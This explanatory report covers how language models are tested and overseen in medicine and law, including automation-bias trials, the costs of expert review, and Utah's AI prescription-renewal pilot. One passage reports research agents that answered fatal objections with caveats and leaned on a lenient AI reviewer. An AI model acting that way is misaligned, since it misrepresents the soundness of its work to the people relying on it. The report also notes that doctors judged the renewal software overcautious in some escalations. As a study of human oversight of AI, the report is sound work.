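patients per group ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of patients who come to harm without and with the model, and 7.84 is the usual value for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. If the model cut serious harm from 5 to 4 per cent, the trial would need about 6,700 patients in each group, or 13,400 in all. Brodeur and colleagues' study of 76 emergency patients was large enough to show a difference in diagnostic accuracy, but far too small to detect such a reduction in harm.

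A trial of a language model in medical practice could still be running when the model is replaced. Researchers could start with results that appear sooner, such as how long patients wait for the right treatment or how many return to hospital within a week. They could also let the hospital update the model during the trial, as long as it records each version and repeats the earlier tests before every change. The trial would then measure the value of having an up-to-date model, but it would provide little evidence about any single release.

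### Which medical objections have weakened

The objection that language models can't diagnose a difficult case from text is now hard to defend. Models from 2024 did better than doctors in several comparisons, including one that used real patient records and blind grading. A doctor who still objects would need to name a specialty or a kind of patient that those tests left out, and surgery would be a reasonable choice. The objection that models can't plan treatment has also weakened, but most of the evidence against it comes from written vignettes and actors playing patients.

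Models are now good at finding out what they need to know from actors and simulated cases, which partly answers the objection that they can't. The objection is still a serious concern when the user is ill and has no medical training. The best trial of that situation found no benefit, but its models are two years old, so it can't settle whether current ones would help.

Doctors who worry about rare but dangerous omissions have the strongest case. The largest gains between model generations were in average scores, while o1-preview showed no clear improvement in listing the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss. None of the studies by Brodeur, Bean or Microsoft measured whether patients recovered sooner or suffered less harm, so a hospital that adopts a model based on these studies should be ready to measure that itself.

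## Testing whether human reviewers catch the model's errors

Hospitals and law firms that adopt language models often promise that a professional will check the output. This protects patients and clients only if the professional notices the errors. She may miss them because of *automation bias*, people's tendency to accept a machine's output when they should question it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two forms of it. A pharmacist makes an error of commission if she follows a model's advice to double a dose that was already right. She makes an error of omission if she overlooks a dangerous combination of drugs because the model didn't flag it.

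A newer model may make fewer errors, but a hospital has to test its staff to find out how many of the remaining errors they will catch.

### How to test a reviewer

Suppose that a hospital wants its pharmacists to check a model's advice on prescriptions. It could take past cases for which it knows the right answer and have the model advise on each. A good model will make few mistakes, so the testers replace some of its right answers with errors of the kind it really makes. They then randomly assign pharmacists to different ways of working, and also score the advice by itself:

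| Condition | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Pharmacist alone | How well she does without help |
| Model alone | What would happen if nobody checked |
| Pharmacist sees the advice, then decides | Ordinary review |
| Pharmacist decides, sees the advice, then may change her mind | Whether forming her own view first protects her |

A hospital that didn't also test the model alone might find that the model helps its pharmacists but never learn that the model would have done better without them.

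The last condition also shows automation bias in individual cases. If a pharmacist answers correctly, then sees wrong advice and switches, the advice misled her. Her agreement with a wrong answer is weaker evidence of bias if she sees the advice first, because she might have made the same mistake alone.

The testers should also count how often pharmacists reject correct advice, since a pharmacist who rejected everything would catch every error. They need to plant many errors to measure the catch rate precisely. If a pharmacist catches 35 out of 50, or 70 per cent, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56 to 81 per cent. The testers should spread the errors thinly among routine cases, because people who find a mistake in every other file will probably look harder than usual.

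### Doctors with GPT-4, and two reviews of the evidence

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a 2024 randomised trial with 50 physicians, found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, gives the scores as 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent, well above both groups.

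Later trials found more benefit from giving doctors AI. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors who used GPT-4 in a 2025 trial on patient care scored higher than those without it, though they took longer. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave some doctors the AI's opinion first and others the AI's opinion as a second opinion. *AI Consilium* reports that both groups did better than doctors using conventional resources. But neither trial showed that doctors with AI do better than the AI alone.

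Researchers have found the same pattern well beyond medicine. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. The same team's 2026 update, *AutoAnalysis*, covers only generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. Both express results as *Hedges' g*:

g = (average score of the combination − average score of the comparison) ÷ standard deviation

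(The full formula includes a small correction for studies with few participants.)

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with whichever did better alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

A g of 0.53 means that the average person with AI would outperform about 70 per cent of people without it. The negative figures mean that, on average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two, human or AI, was better alone. The loss looks larger in 2026, but the plausible ranges overlap, so it may not have changed. There is no sign that generative AI has removed it.

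In both analyses, results varied widely between experiments. Only 171 of the 1,955 results in the 2026 analysis come from experiments that tested the AI alone. AI agents also did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage.

The 2024 analysis suggests why combinations fall short. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI by 0.54. One experiment used the same set-up for several tasks, including these two:

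| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI. People judging hotel reviews did little better than chance, and they were probably no better at telling when the AI was wrong.

### What happens when researchers plant errors

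The clearest evidence of automation bias with a language model comes from a trial held in Pakistan from June to August 2025. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore GPT-4o's recommendations. Half the physicians got the original recommendations, and the rest got versions with deliberate errors in three of the cases.

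Physicians offered the original recommendations scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered the flawed ones scored 73.3 per cent, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the gap on those cases was about 28 points. About 70 per cent of participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who did was presumably larger.

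Automation bias accounts for only part of this gap. In the three altered cases, one group had bad advice and the other had good advice, so the gap also includes the benefit of the good advice. A group without AI would have shown how much harm the bad advice did by itself, but the trial didn't have one.

It is no answer to this trial that GPT-4o is an old model, because the researchers put the errors there themselves. What a newer model changes is how often a doctor meets an error:

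errors that get through = cases × model's error rate × share of errors the reviewer accepts

Suppose a model errs in 10 per cent of 1,000 cases and its reviewers accept 40 per cent of the errors, so 40 get through. Its successor errs in only 2 per cent, but the reviewers trust it so much that they accept 80 per cent of its errors. Only 16 get through, even though the reviewers' catch rate has fallen from 60 to 20 per cent. A more accurate model can therefore make patients safer even as it makes reviewers less vigilant.

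Experience helps reviewers catch an AI's errors, but even experienced reviewers miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent. The AI was simulated, and the experiment did not involve language models.

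Experts can also overlook errors that a model makes unprompted. In *Human and AI collaboration failures and model performance gaps in cardiac surgery* (*European Heart Journal – Digital Health*, 2026), senior surgeons wrote 15 realistic scenarios with reference answers. Five models, including GPT-4 and o1, responded to the scenarios. Other senior surgeons rated the responses on ten dimensions without knowing which model had written them. The raters then saw the reference answers and could revise their ratings.

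The surgeons changed 7.57 per cent of ratings from positive to negative and 2.59 per cent from negative to positive. On the five most important dimensions, they changed 10.16 per cent from positive to negative. Their most common mistake was accepting a flawed answer at first reading. The newer model, o1, did better here too, with a median score of 0.896 compared with 0.667 for GPT-4, but all five models were weak on patient safety.

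These percentages are shares of all ratings, so they don't show what proportion of the errors the surgeons missed. The surgeons may also have deferred to the reference answers, which would be a separate bias. A follow-up study could test for this by giving some surgeons a reference answer with a planted mistake.

### Rescuing wrong answers and spoiling right ones

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 dermatology physicians answer multiple-choice questions before and after seeing a model's answer. The model, Llama 4 Scout, ran inside a system called CORA that searches guidelines and textbooks and cites what it finds. Each physician answered 16 questions, for a total of 736 decisions. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

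This looks like a success, and for the physicians it was. But the published counts also allow a comparison with CORA alone, which was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5 per cent:

| | CORA right | CORA wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician's final answer right | 577 | 31 | 608 |
| Physician's final answer wrong | 67 | 61 | 128 |
| Total | 644 | 92 | 736 |

As reviewers, the physicians rescued 31 of CORA's 92 wrong answers and spoiled 67 of its right ones, mostly by sticking to their own mistakes. The hospital would have had 36 more right answers if it had used CORA without them. (The questions came from public benchmarks, which the model may have seen in training, so its advantage on real patients could be smaller.)

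Automation bias can look rare or common depending on which decisions are counted. The physicians gave up a right answer after seeing CORA's wrong one 17 times. That is 2 per cent of all decisions, but 35 per cent of the 48 in which the physician was right and CORA was wrong, the only ones where this could happen. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists using AI that it doesn't describe as a language model, reports a rate of 7 per cent because it divides 38 such cases by all 560 assessments. Counting only the decisions where a right answer could be lost this way is more useful to a hospital that wants to know what its staff will do when the model is wrong.

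Citations seem to have made the physicians less careful. They kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought that none of CORA's sources supported its wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought that at least one did. A lawyer who sees a genuine case cited beside a claim could easily react the same way. But Chanda and colleagues didn't randomise the citations, and a physician who already found the wrong answer convincing may have read the source more generously.

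Some studies don't find that doctors trust AI too much. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises an experiment in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than most of them, but using it didn't help them on average because they gave its advice too little weight. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a clinical trial of a chatbot that prepares patients' referrals to specialists. Doctors' notes written with and without the chatbot's help were almost impossible to tell apart, which is good evidence that the doctors weren't copying it but doesn't show that they would have caught a serious error.

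### Losing the skill that review depends on

A reviewer who always works with a model may gradually lose the ability to do the task without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* that after clinics in Poland introduced AI, their experienced doctors found precancerous growths in a smaller share of the examinations they did without it than they had before.

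That AI highlights suspicious areas on a video screen and isn't a language model. The study also compared two periods instead of randomly assigning doctors, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the decline. The study still describes a real risk for anyone whose job becomes checking a model's output. A hospital that uses a language model could watch for the same problem by having staff handle a few cases a month without it and tracking their accuracy. Most of the trials above last a single session, so they can't detect a loss of skill over months.

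### Two research papers that worked but did not persuade

Some work passes every automatic check and still isn't good enough. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to the web. The original researchers, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the results as if they were submissions to a leading conference.

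The agents handled the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments, repairing broken computing environments and supplying code to reproduce every result. Nine of the 11 collaborators who had made predictions underestimated the model, expecting the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. But the original researchers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent concluded from a few failed ideas that no such idea could work, which its reviewer called "a huge leap". A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar faults.

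The agents' main AI reviewer raised many of the same objections as the human experts and never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds of revision. But it listed the fatal objections among numerous minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats when they should have started again. They also gave too much weight to a more lenient AI tool that had recommended accepting early drafts. The human experts' contribution was to recognise which faults mattered most.

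The experts knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. The AI reviewer was given no good papers, so we can't rule out that it rejects everything. Mixing the agents' papers with unlabelled human ones of varying quality would test both the experts and the AI reviewer.

### When there is twice as much to review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double output, measured in *pull requests* (proposed changes to a program). Colleagues normally review a pull request before somebody *merges* it into the program. If the change causes trouble later, a developer can *revert* (undo) it.

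| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

Reviewers left more pull requests without comment because the workload grew faster than their number, not because they had become lazy. Total pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. At those rates, reviewers commented on roughly two-thirds more pull requests than before, but the number that received no comment quadrupled.

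He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although the share of pull requests that nobody merged rose from 9 to 15 per cent. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These results are evidence against the fear that AI would fill the program with obviously broken code.

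Merge and revert rates can't show that quality held up, however. The merge rate depends on how strict reviewers are, so it can stay high because the code is good or because nobody is reading it closely. Developers revert a change only after somebody notices a problem, and a security weakness might stay hidden for years. Suppose that 40 of every 1,000 changes used to be faulty, and developers soon found and reverted half of them. Now 80 are faulty, but developers review less and find only a quarter of them. The revert rate is 2 per cent in both periods, while the number of hidden faults has risen from 20 to 60.

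A steady rate can also hide a growing amount of work. Reverts per developer rose about 1.4-fold, more slowly than pull requests, but developers still had more failures to deal with. To learn whether quality had changed, the company could ask senior engineers to review a random sample of merged changes from each period without knowing who or what wrote them.

The study also can't show how much newer models contributed. The company adopted Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 while its developers were using AI more every month. When the researchers tested an invented model release in August 2025, its apparent effect was as large as those of the real releases.

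Evidence from other software projects is mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that developers closed most pull requests written jointly by people and AI without an explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations and found that the review rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower than for others. That gap disappeared when results were weighted by contributor, so it may reflect who uses AI more than how reviewers treat AI-written code. But reviewers wrote fewer comments per line of code over time.

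### When the model is better than its reviewer

Some people argue that human review will soon add little, because a reviewer who is worse than the model can only make its work worse. The emergency-room study, in which o1 outscored two senior doctors, makes this more than a theoretical concern. Whether review helps depends on two rates:

gain from review = wrong answers × share she rescues − right answers × share she spoils

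Physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues corrected 34 per cent of wrong answers and changed 10 per cent of right answers to wrong ones. At those rates, review would improve results only if the model were wrong more than about 24 per cent of the time. CORA was wrong 12.5 per cent of the time. If a model were wrong 5 per cent of the time, the same reviewers would correct about two answers in 100 and introduce errors into about ten. Reviewers who don't change how they work therefore become less useful as models improve, and can eventually introduce more errors than they correct.

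Some evidence supports the reply that better-designed review can change both rates. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on benchmarks and a green, amber or red signal for each case, based on ratings from three models from different families. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half, with a plausible range from 1.4 to 13.9.

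This shows that the design of review matters, but part of the improvement came from adding more AI. The three models might have done as well without the physicians. A trial meant to show the value of human review should therefore score the models separately from the physicians.

Other changes have weaker support:

- **Deciding first.** According to *Trusting the Tool*, asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance. But Chanda and colleagues' physicians did this and still gave up a third of their right answers when CORA was wrong.
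- **Telling reviewers how their cases turned out.** *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 74 papers from the 2024 meta-analysis. Explanations from the AI went with better joint results when people also got feedback on outcomes, and with worse ones when they didn't.
- **Dividing the work.** In the 2026 meta-analysis, people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that other features of those experiments could explain the difference.
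- **Reviewing only doubtful cases.** The symposium report describes a proposal to let AI read the X-rays it is confident about and leave the rest to clinicians.

Choosing which answers to doubt is difficult. If the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study could have overruled CORA only when they thought no source supported its answer, they would have corrected 23 wrong answers but changed at least 33 right ones to wrong ones. Their accuracy would have been about 86 per cent, better than the 82.6 per cent they achieved but slightly below CORA's 87.5 per cent.

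The argument against review is strongest when the reviewer repeats the model's task with the same information and less skill, as in most of these experiments. It is much weaker when the reviewer has information the model lacks, such as how ill the patient looks, or when checking an answer is easier than producing it, as with a legal citation. Average accuracy also weights all mistakes equally, so a pharmacist who introduces ten harmless errors and stops one fatal dose lowers the score despite saving a life. The hospital's test should therefore record the severity of each error that pharmacists correct or introduce, and give them the patient information they would have at work.

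## Deciding which work an expert must still review

As a model improves, reviewers find fewer errors but spend just as long looking for them. A hospital or law firm that adopts a better model has to decide which reviews are still worth the time, and which it owes to patients or clients no matter how rarely the model makes mistakes.

### The price of catching one error

Review is worth its cost when:

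error rate × detection rate × loss per error > cost of one review

The detection rate is the share of errors that reviewers catch and correct. The table shows the rule applied to 1,000 outputs from each of two invented models. In this example, reviewers become less vigilant with the newer model because they seldom find errors.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 4% | 1% |
| Errors in 1,000 outputs | 40 | 10 |
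| Detection rate | 70% | 40% |
| Errors that reviewers catch | 28 | 4 |
| Errors that get through | 12 | 6 |
| Reviews needed to catch one error | 36 | 250 |

With the new model, expert review is worthwhile only if an error would cost more than 250 times as much as the review. If a pharmacist spends five minutes checking a prescription, and that time costs £5, the threshold is £1,250. A wrong dose of a blood thinner could easily cost more than that, but a clumsy sentence in a patient leaflet would not. If a solicitor spends an hour checking a contract, at a cost of £200, the threshold is £50,000. Her review would probably be worthwhile for the sale of a business, but not for a £3,000 order of office furniture.

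The firm should keep reviewing the new model's work if the four errors that reviewers would still catch are worth the cost of 1,000 reviews. This is true even though only 10 errors would get through without review, fewer than the 12 that get past reviewers of the old model. The firm could also try to improve the reviews. If reviewers still caught 70 per cent of errors, they would catch one in about every 143 reviews instead of every 250.

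The loss in the formula should be the average for the errors that reviewers catch. Suppose that nine of the new model's ten errors would cost £100 each and the tenth would cost £50,000. At £5 each, 1,000 reviews cost £5,000. Catching four minor errors would save £400, while catching the serious one and three minor ones would save £50,300. A firm that plants errors to test its reviewers should therefore include serious ones and count them separately.

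The rule also leaves out correct answers that reviewers change to wrong ones. Four such changes, if equally harmful, would cancel out the benefit of the four errors they caught.

### Choosing what to review

| Approach | What it misses | What to measure first |
|---|---|---|
| Review everything | Errors that reviewers overlook | Detection rate and time per review |
| Review a random sample | Nearly all individual errors, because nobody looks at the rest | Error rate in the sample and detection rate |
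| Review what the model or a second checker flags | Errors that the model makes confidently or the checker shares | Share of errors flagged and share of flags that are false alarms |
| Review only high-stakes work | Serious errors in work that looked routine | How often errors occur in each category, and how serious they are |

Checking a random sample helps the firm monitor the model but does little to protect any particular client. If the firm checks 100 of the new model's 1,000 outputs, the sample will contain about one error, which the reviewers will probably miss. Sampling can also be slow to reveal that a model has got worse. If the error rate rose from 1 to 4 per cent, reviewers who caught 40 per cent of errors would still have about a one-in-five chance of finding none in a sample of 100. The firm should therefore give reviewers more time per item than in a full review.

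Flagging can make review much more efficient. Suppose that a checker flags 100 of the 1,000 outputs, including six of the ten errors, and that reviewers catch 70 per cent of the errors in work they know is doubtful. They would catch about four errors in 100 reviews, as many as they caught before in 1,000. But the four errors that the checker didn't flag would reach clients unreviewed.

In his study of legal citations, Demir compares ways of using a second model with a simple score:

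total cost = k × wrong citations + unnecessary look-ups

Here k is the number of look-ups that would be as bad as one wrong citation. The second model spared Gemini 3.8 Flash's users 90 wrong citations but gave them 97 extra look-ups, so it is worth adding when k is above about 1.1. If k is 10, it cuts the combined burden of wrong citations and look-ups by about 43 per cent.

Some of Demir's other methods send an item to a person, or to another model, depending on a confidence threshold. He chose the thresholds using 30 per cent of the items and tested them on the rest. A firm should also choose its threshold using some past cases and test it on others, because a threshold will look better on the cases it was chosen to suit than on new ones.

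Reviewing only high-stakes work requires recognising it. Renewing a prescription looks routine, but the American College of Physicians points out that it may require a doctor to consider new symptoms, laboratory results and other medicines. The request may also be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. Someone who sorts requests by drug name would miss the renewals that need a doctor's judgement.

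Most organisations would do better to combine these approaches. Experts could review all high-stakes and flagged work, plus a random sample of the rest to find out what the categories and flags miss.

### When to go back to full review

A firm should test a new release before reducing expert review, even if the developer reports a lower error rate. The new model may fail on different tasks, and its confidence ratings may no longer identify doubtful answers. The firm should also retest after changing the model's instructions, tools or database, or when it starts using the model for a different kind of client.

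The test should cover the model, the flags and the reviewers. The firm can run the old and new models on the same cases to look for regressions, check how many of the new model's errors are flagged, and plant errors to see how many its staff catch. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the new model errs on fewer than one output in 100, the firm would need about 300 cases without an error. Until it has the results, it should keep reviewing everything it reviewed before.

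Developers sometimes change a model without changing its name, so waiting for an announcement isn't enough. Running the same small set of cases every month, say 30, could reveal a large drop in quality. Good results wouldn't justify reducing review, because so few cases can't establish that serious errors are rare.

### Reasons for oversight that don't depend on error rates

Some objections would still apply even if a model made fewer mistakes than any reviewer. A pilot in Utah has drawn such objections. Since January 2026, the state has been testing prescription-renewal software from Doctronic, a health technology company, and it plans to reduce doctors' review in stages. John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that medicine is about "judgment, context, and accountability" as well as finding an answer. Researchers can test judgement and the use of context,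 and good results should weaken those parts of his objection, but test scores can't settle who is accountable.

Accountability means somebody has to explain a decision, correct it if it's wrong, and face a penalty if it was careless. People may also want a say in whether software is used to make the decision at all, which is a matter of consent. And if a housing charity uses software to decide that a tenant doesn't qualify for help, she should be able to appeal to someone who can change the decision.

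Another reason to involve people is that their values differ. A blood thinner might lower an 85-year-old's risk of a stroke but raise her risk of serious bleeding. Even if a model estimated both risks perfectly, the estimates wouldn't show which risk she would rather take.

The best reply is that none of these reasons requires an expert to check every output. The choice about the blood thinner belongs to the patient, so someone has to ask her, and a doctor who approves the model's advice without speaking to her hasn't done that. A company can accept legal responsibility and buy insurance. A charity can let applicants appeal to a person without having that person review every case. But a doctor who signs hundreds of renewals without reading them takes the blame for decisions the doctor didn't make.

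Review can also hurt people by making them wait. Medical Economics (2026) quotes the example of someone who runs out of blood pressure tablets, can't get an appointment for three weeks and skips doses, which raises the risk of a stroke or heart attack. If review protected one patient in 1,000 from a model's error but the wait harmed two, review would do more harm than good even if it were free. The decision rule should count harm from delay against review.

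The software should also be compared with what doctors actually do when they renew prescriptions. Doctronic's proposal to the state claims that clinicians often renew them without any contact with the patient. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) likewise weighs the benefits of giving the software a patient's full medical record against what clinicians usually know when they renew a prescription.

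The argument about delay needs better evidence. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that failure to take medicines causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that about 30 per cent of the problem comes from difficulty getting prescriptions. But his examples of that difficulty include being unable to afford the medicine, which a faster renewal wouldn't fix. Where the law allows, a pharmacist could also supply a few days' tablets while a doctor reviews the request.

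Even so, the reply is convincing against the claim that a professional must approve every output. It is much less convincing against the narrower demand that a named person or company be accountable for the system and that anyone it affects be able to refuse it and reach a human. Patients have little choice but to consent if refusing the system means going without the medicine for three weeks.

### What courts and the EU require

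Lawyers can't use the decision rule to avoid checking citations, because better models don't reduce their duty to the court. According to Demir, the State Bar of California has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. A Texas proposal would require everyone who signs a filing to represent that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. California also requires its courts to adopt policies on generative AI that deal with invented material.

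Appeal courts already punish lawyers for unverified citations with fines, orders to pay fees and referrals to the bar. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), the California Court of Appeal fined a lawyer $10,000 over a brief in which 21 of 23 case quotations were invented. It held that lawyers must personally read and verify every citation they file. This duty is stricter than having to confirm that each case exists, and it would also prevent the common mistake of citing a real case for something it doesn't support.

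The European Union's AI Act regulates both the design and the use of AI systems. Article 14 requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. Some systems that help judges research the law count as high-risk, but a solicitor's own research tool generally does not.

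Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't require someone to review every output, except that two people must confirm matches from certain systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features. Oversight must be proportionate to the risk, so a hospital could comply while reviewing only some outputs, as long as the people responsible could actually intervene. These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system.

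### Utah's prescription renewals

State and federal law don't technically allow software to handle prescriptions. But the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Utah has waived its requirements and the US Food and Drug Administration has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene.

Doctronic's software can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Patients must consent and can ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists can refer any renewal to one. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which all the parties signed, reduces doctors' review in three stages:

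| Stage | What doctors review |
|---|---|
| First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, after it has gone |
| Later patients | 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month |

The pilot covers about 190 drugs. Michelle Mello, a health law professor, says in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that most of them are low risk. But along with vitamin D, the list includes the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms. Under the decision rule, doctors should keep reviewing blood thinner renewals long after they stop reviewing vitamin renewals, but the agreement's stages depend only on the number of patients. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* describes a stricter plan, in which doctors check the first 250 prescriptions in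 each class of drug.

In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board called for the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made. State officials refused, mainly because a doctor was still approving every renewal, and promised that the software would have to prove consistently safe before moving to the next stage (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation*, 2026).

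Fierce Healthcare reports that in the first five months the software recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and reviewing doctors agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. In the other 9 per cent, they asked for more information and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two doctors approved 97 per cent of the recommendations. Doctors thought 31 per cent of the software's escalations for clinical reasons were too cautious.

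The 97 per cent figure is biased in the software's favour because the second doctor looked only at renewals that the first had questioned, so a second opinion could raise the approval rate but never lower it. A fairer check would also give the second doctor some renewals that the first had approved. The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, who judged each case on the information that the software had collected and might not have known if it had failed to ask about a symptom.

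About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that nobody had reported a serious safety incident, and that Doctronic had rated the risk in disputed cases no higher than "minor-to-moderate". Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses. The state has since begun an independent evaluation, according to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board.

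The pilot was still in its first stage after seven months, so these results come from software working with a doctor's approval. They can't show how safe the software would be without that approval, or whether faster renewals keep patients healthier. At three months, the state had no robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later stages.

#### How much agreement is enough?

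The Utah Department of Commerce has set numerical targets for other companies, including Legion Health, whose software renews psychiatric prescriptions. The software must agree with doctors on more than 98 per cent of its first 250 requests and more than 99 per cent of the next 1,000. If doctors would disagree with it on 3 per cent of requests on average, it would have about a one-in-eight chance of passing the first stage. It would almost certainly fail the second, but during that stage its prescriptions would reach pharmacies before a doctor had seen them.

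Agreement is also a poor measure of accuracy. A doctor who approves everything without reading it will agree with the software 100 per cent of the time, while careful doctors may disagree too often for any system to pass. The state's presentation reports that doctors agree with Doctronic's software about as often as they agree with each other. If that rate is around 91 per cent, another doctor might fail Legion's test. Planting errors among the renewals would show how much of the agreement comes from careful review.

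Nolla Health's software writes first-time prescriptions for acne creams and gels. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), the software must reach at least 95 per cent agreement and, as a separate safety target, must not miss a single "hard stop", a case it has to send to a doctor immediately because the patient isn't eligible for the drug. The separate target is sensible because a high average agreement rate doesn't make up for missing a dangerous case.

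However, the first stage of Nolla's pilot has only 100 patients, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). If ten of them ought to trigger a hard stop and the software catches all ten, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 26 per cent. That risk may be acceptable for acne cream, whose worst effects are mostly redness and peeling, but it wouldn't be for a blood thinner.

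#### Who answers for a renewal

Patients harmed by Doctronic's software can still sue. The company has malpractice insurance that holds the software to the same standard as a doctor, although Mello notes that courts haven't yet settled how liability applies in such cases.

Professional discipline is weaker, because Utah has agreed not to discipline clinicians who rely on the software only as the named prescriber and have no direct contact with the patient. In the later stages, a renewal could therefore carry the name of a doctor who never saw it and wouldn't face a licensing penalty if it was wrong. Insurance may compensate the patient, but the state should also name someone with the power to stop the system whom it can discipline for failing to do so.

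Public Citizen, a consumer group, objects that pilots of this kind make human review occasional when it should be continuous. Monthly checks could reveal a fault that affects many patients, but they can't protect someone whose dangerous renewal isn't in the sample. The objection is therefore strongest for drugs where a single mistake could kill.

Reduced review would also be risky if the software changed after passing its tests. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals after doctors found it overcautious. Tuning could spare patients unnecessary delays, but it could also make the software approve renewals it would previously have sent to a doctor. The earlier agreement rates would no longer apply to the system in use, so until the company has tested the new version, doctors should go back to approving each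 renewal before it reaches the pharmacy.
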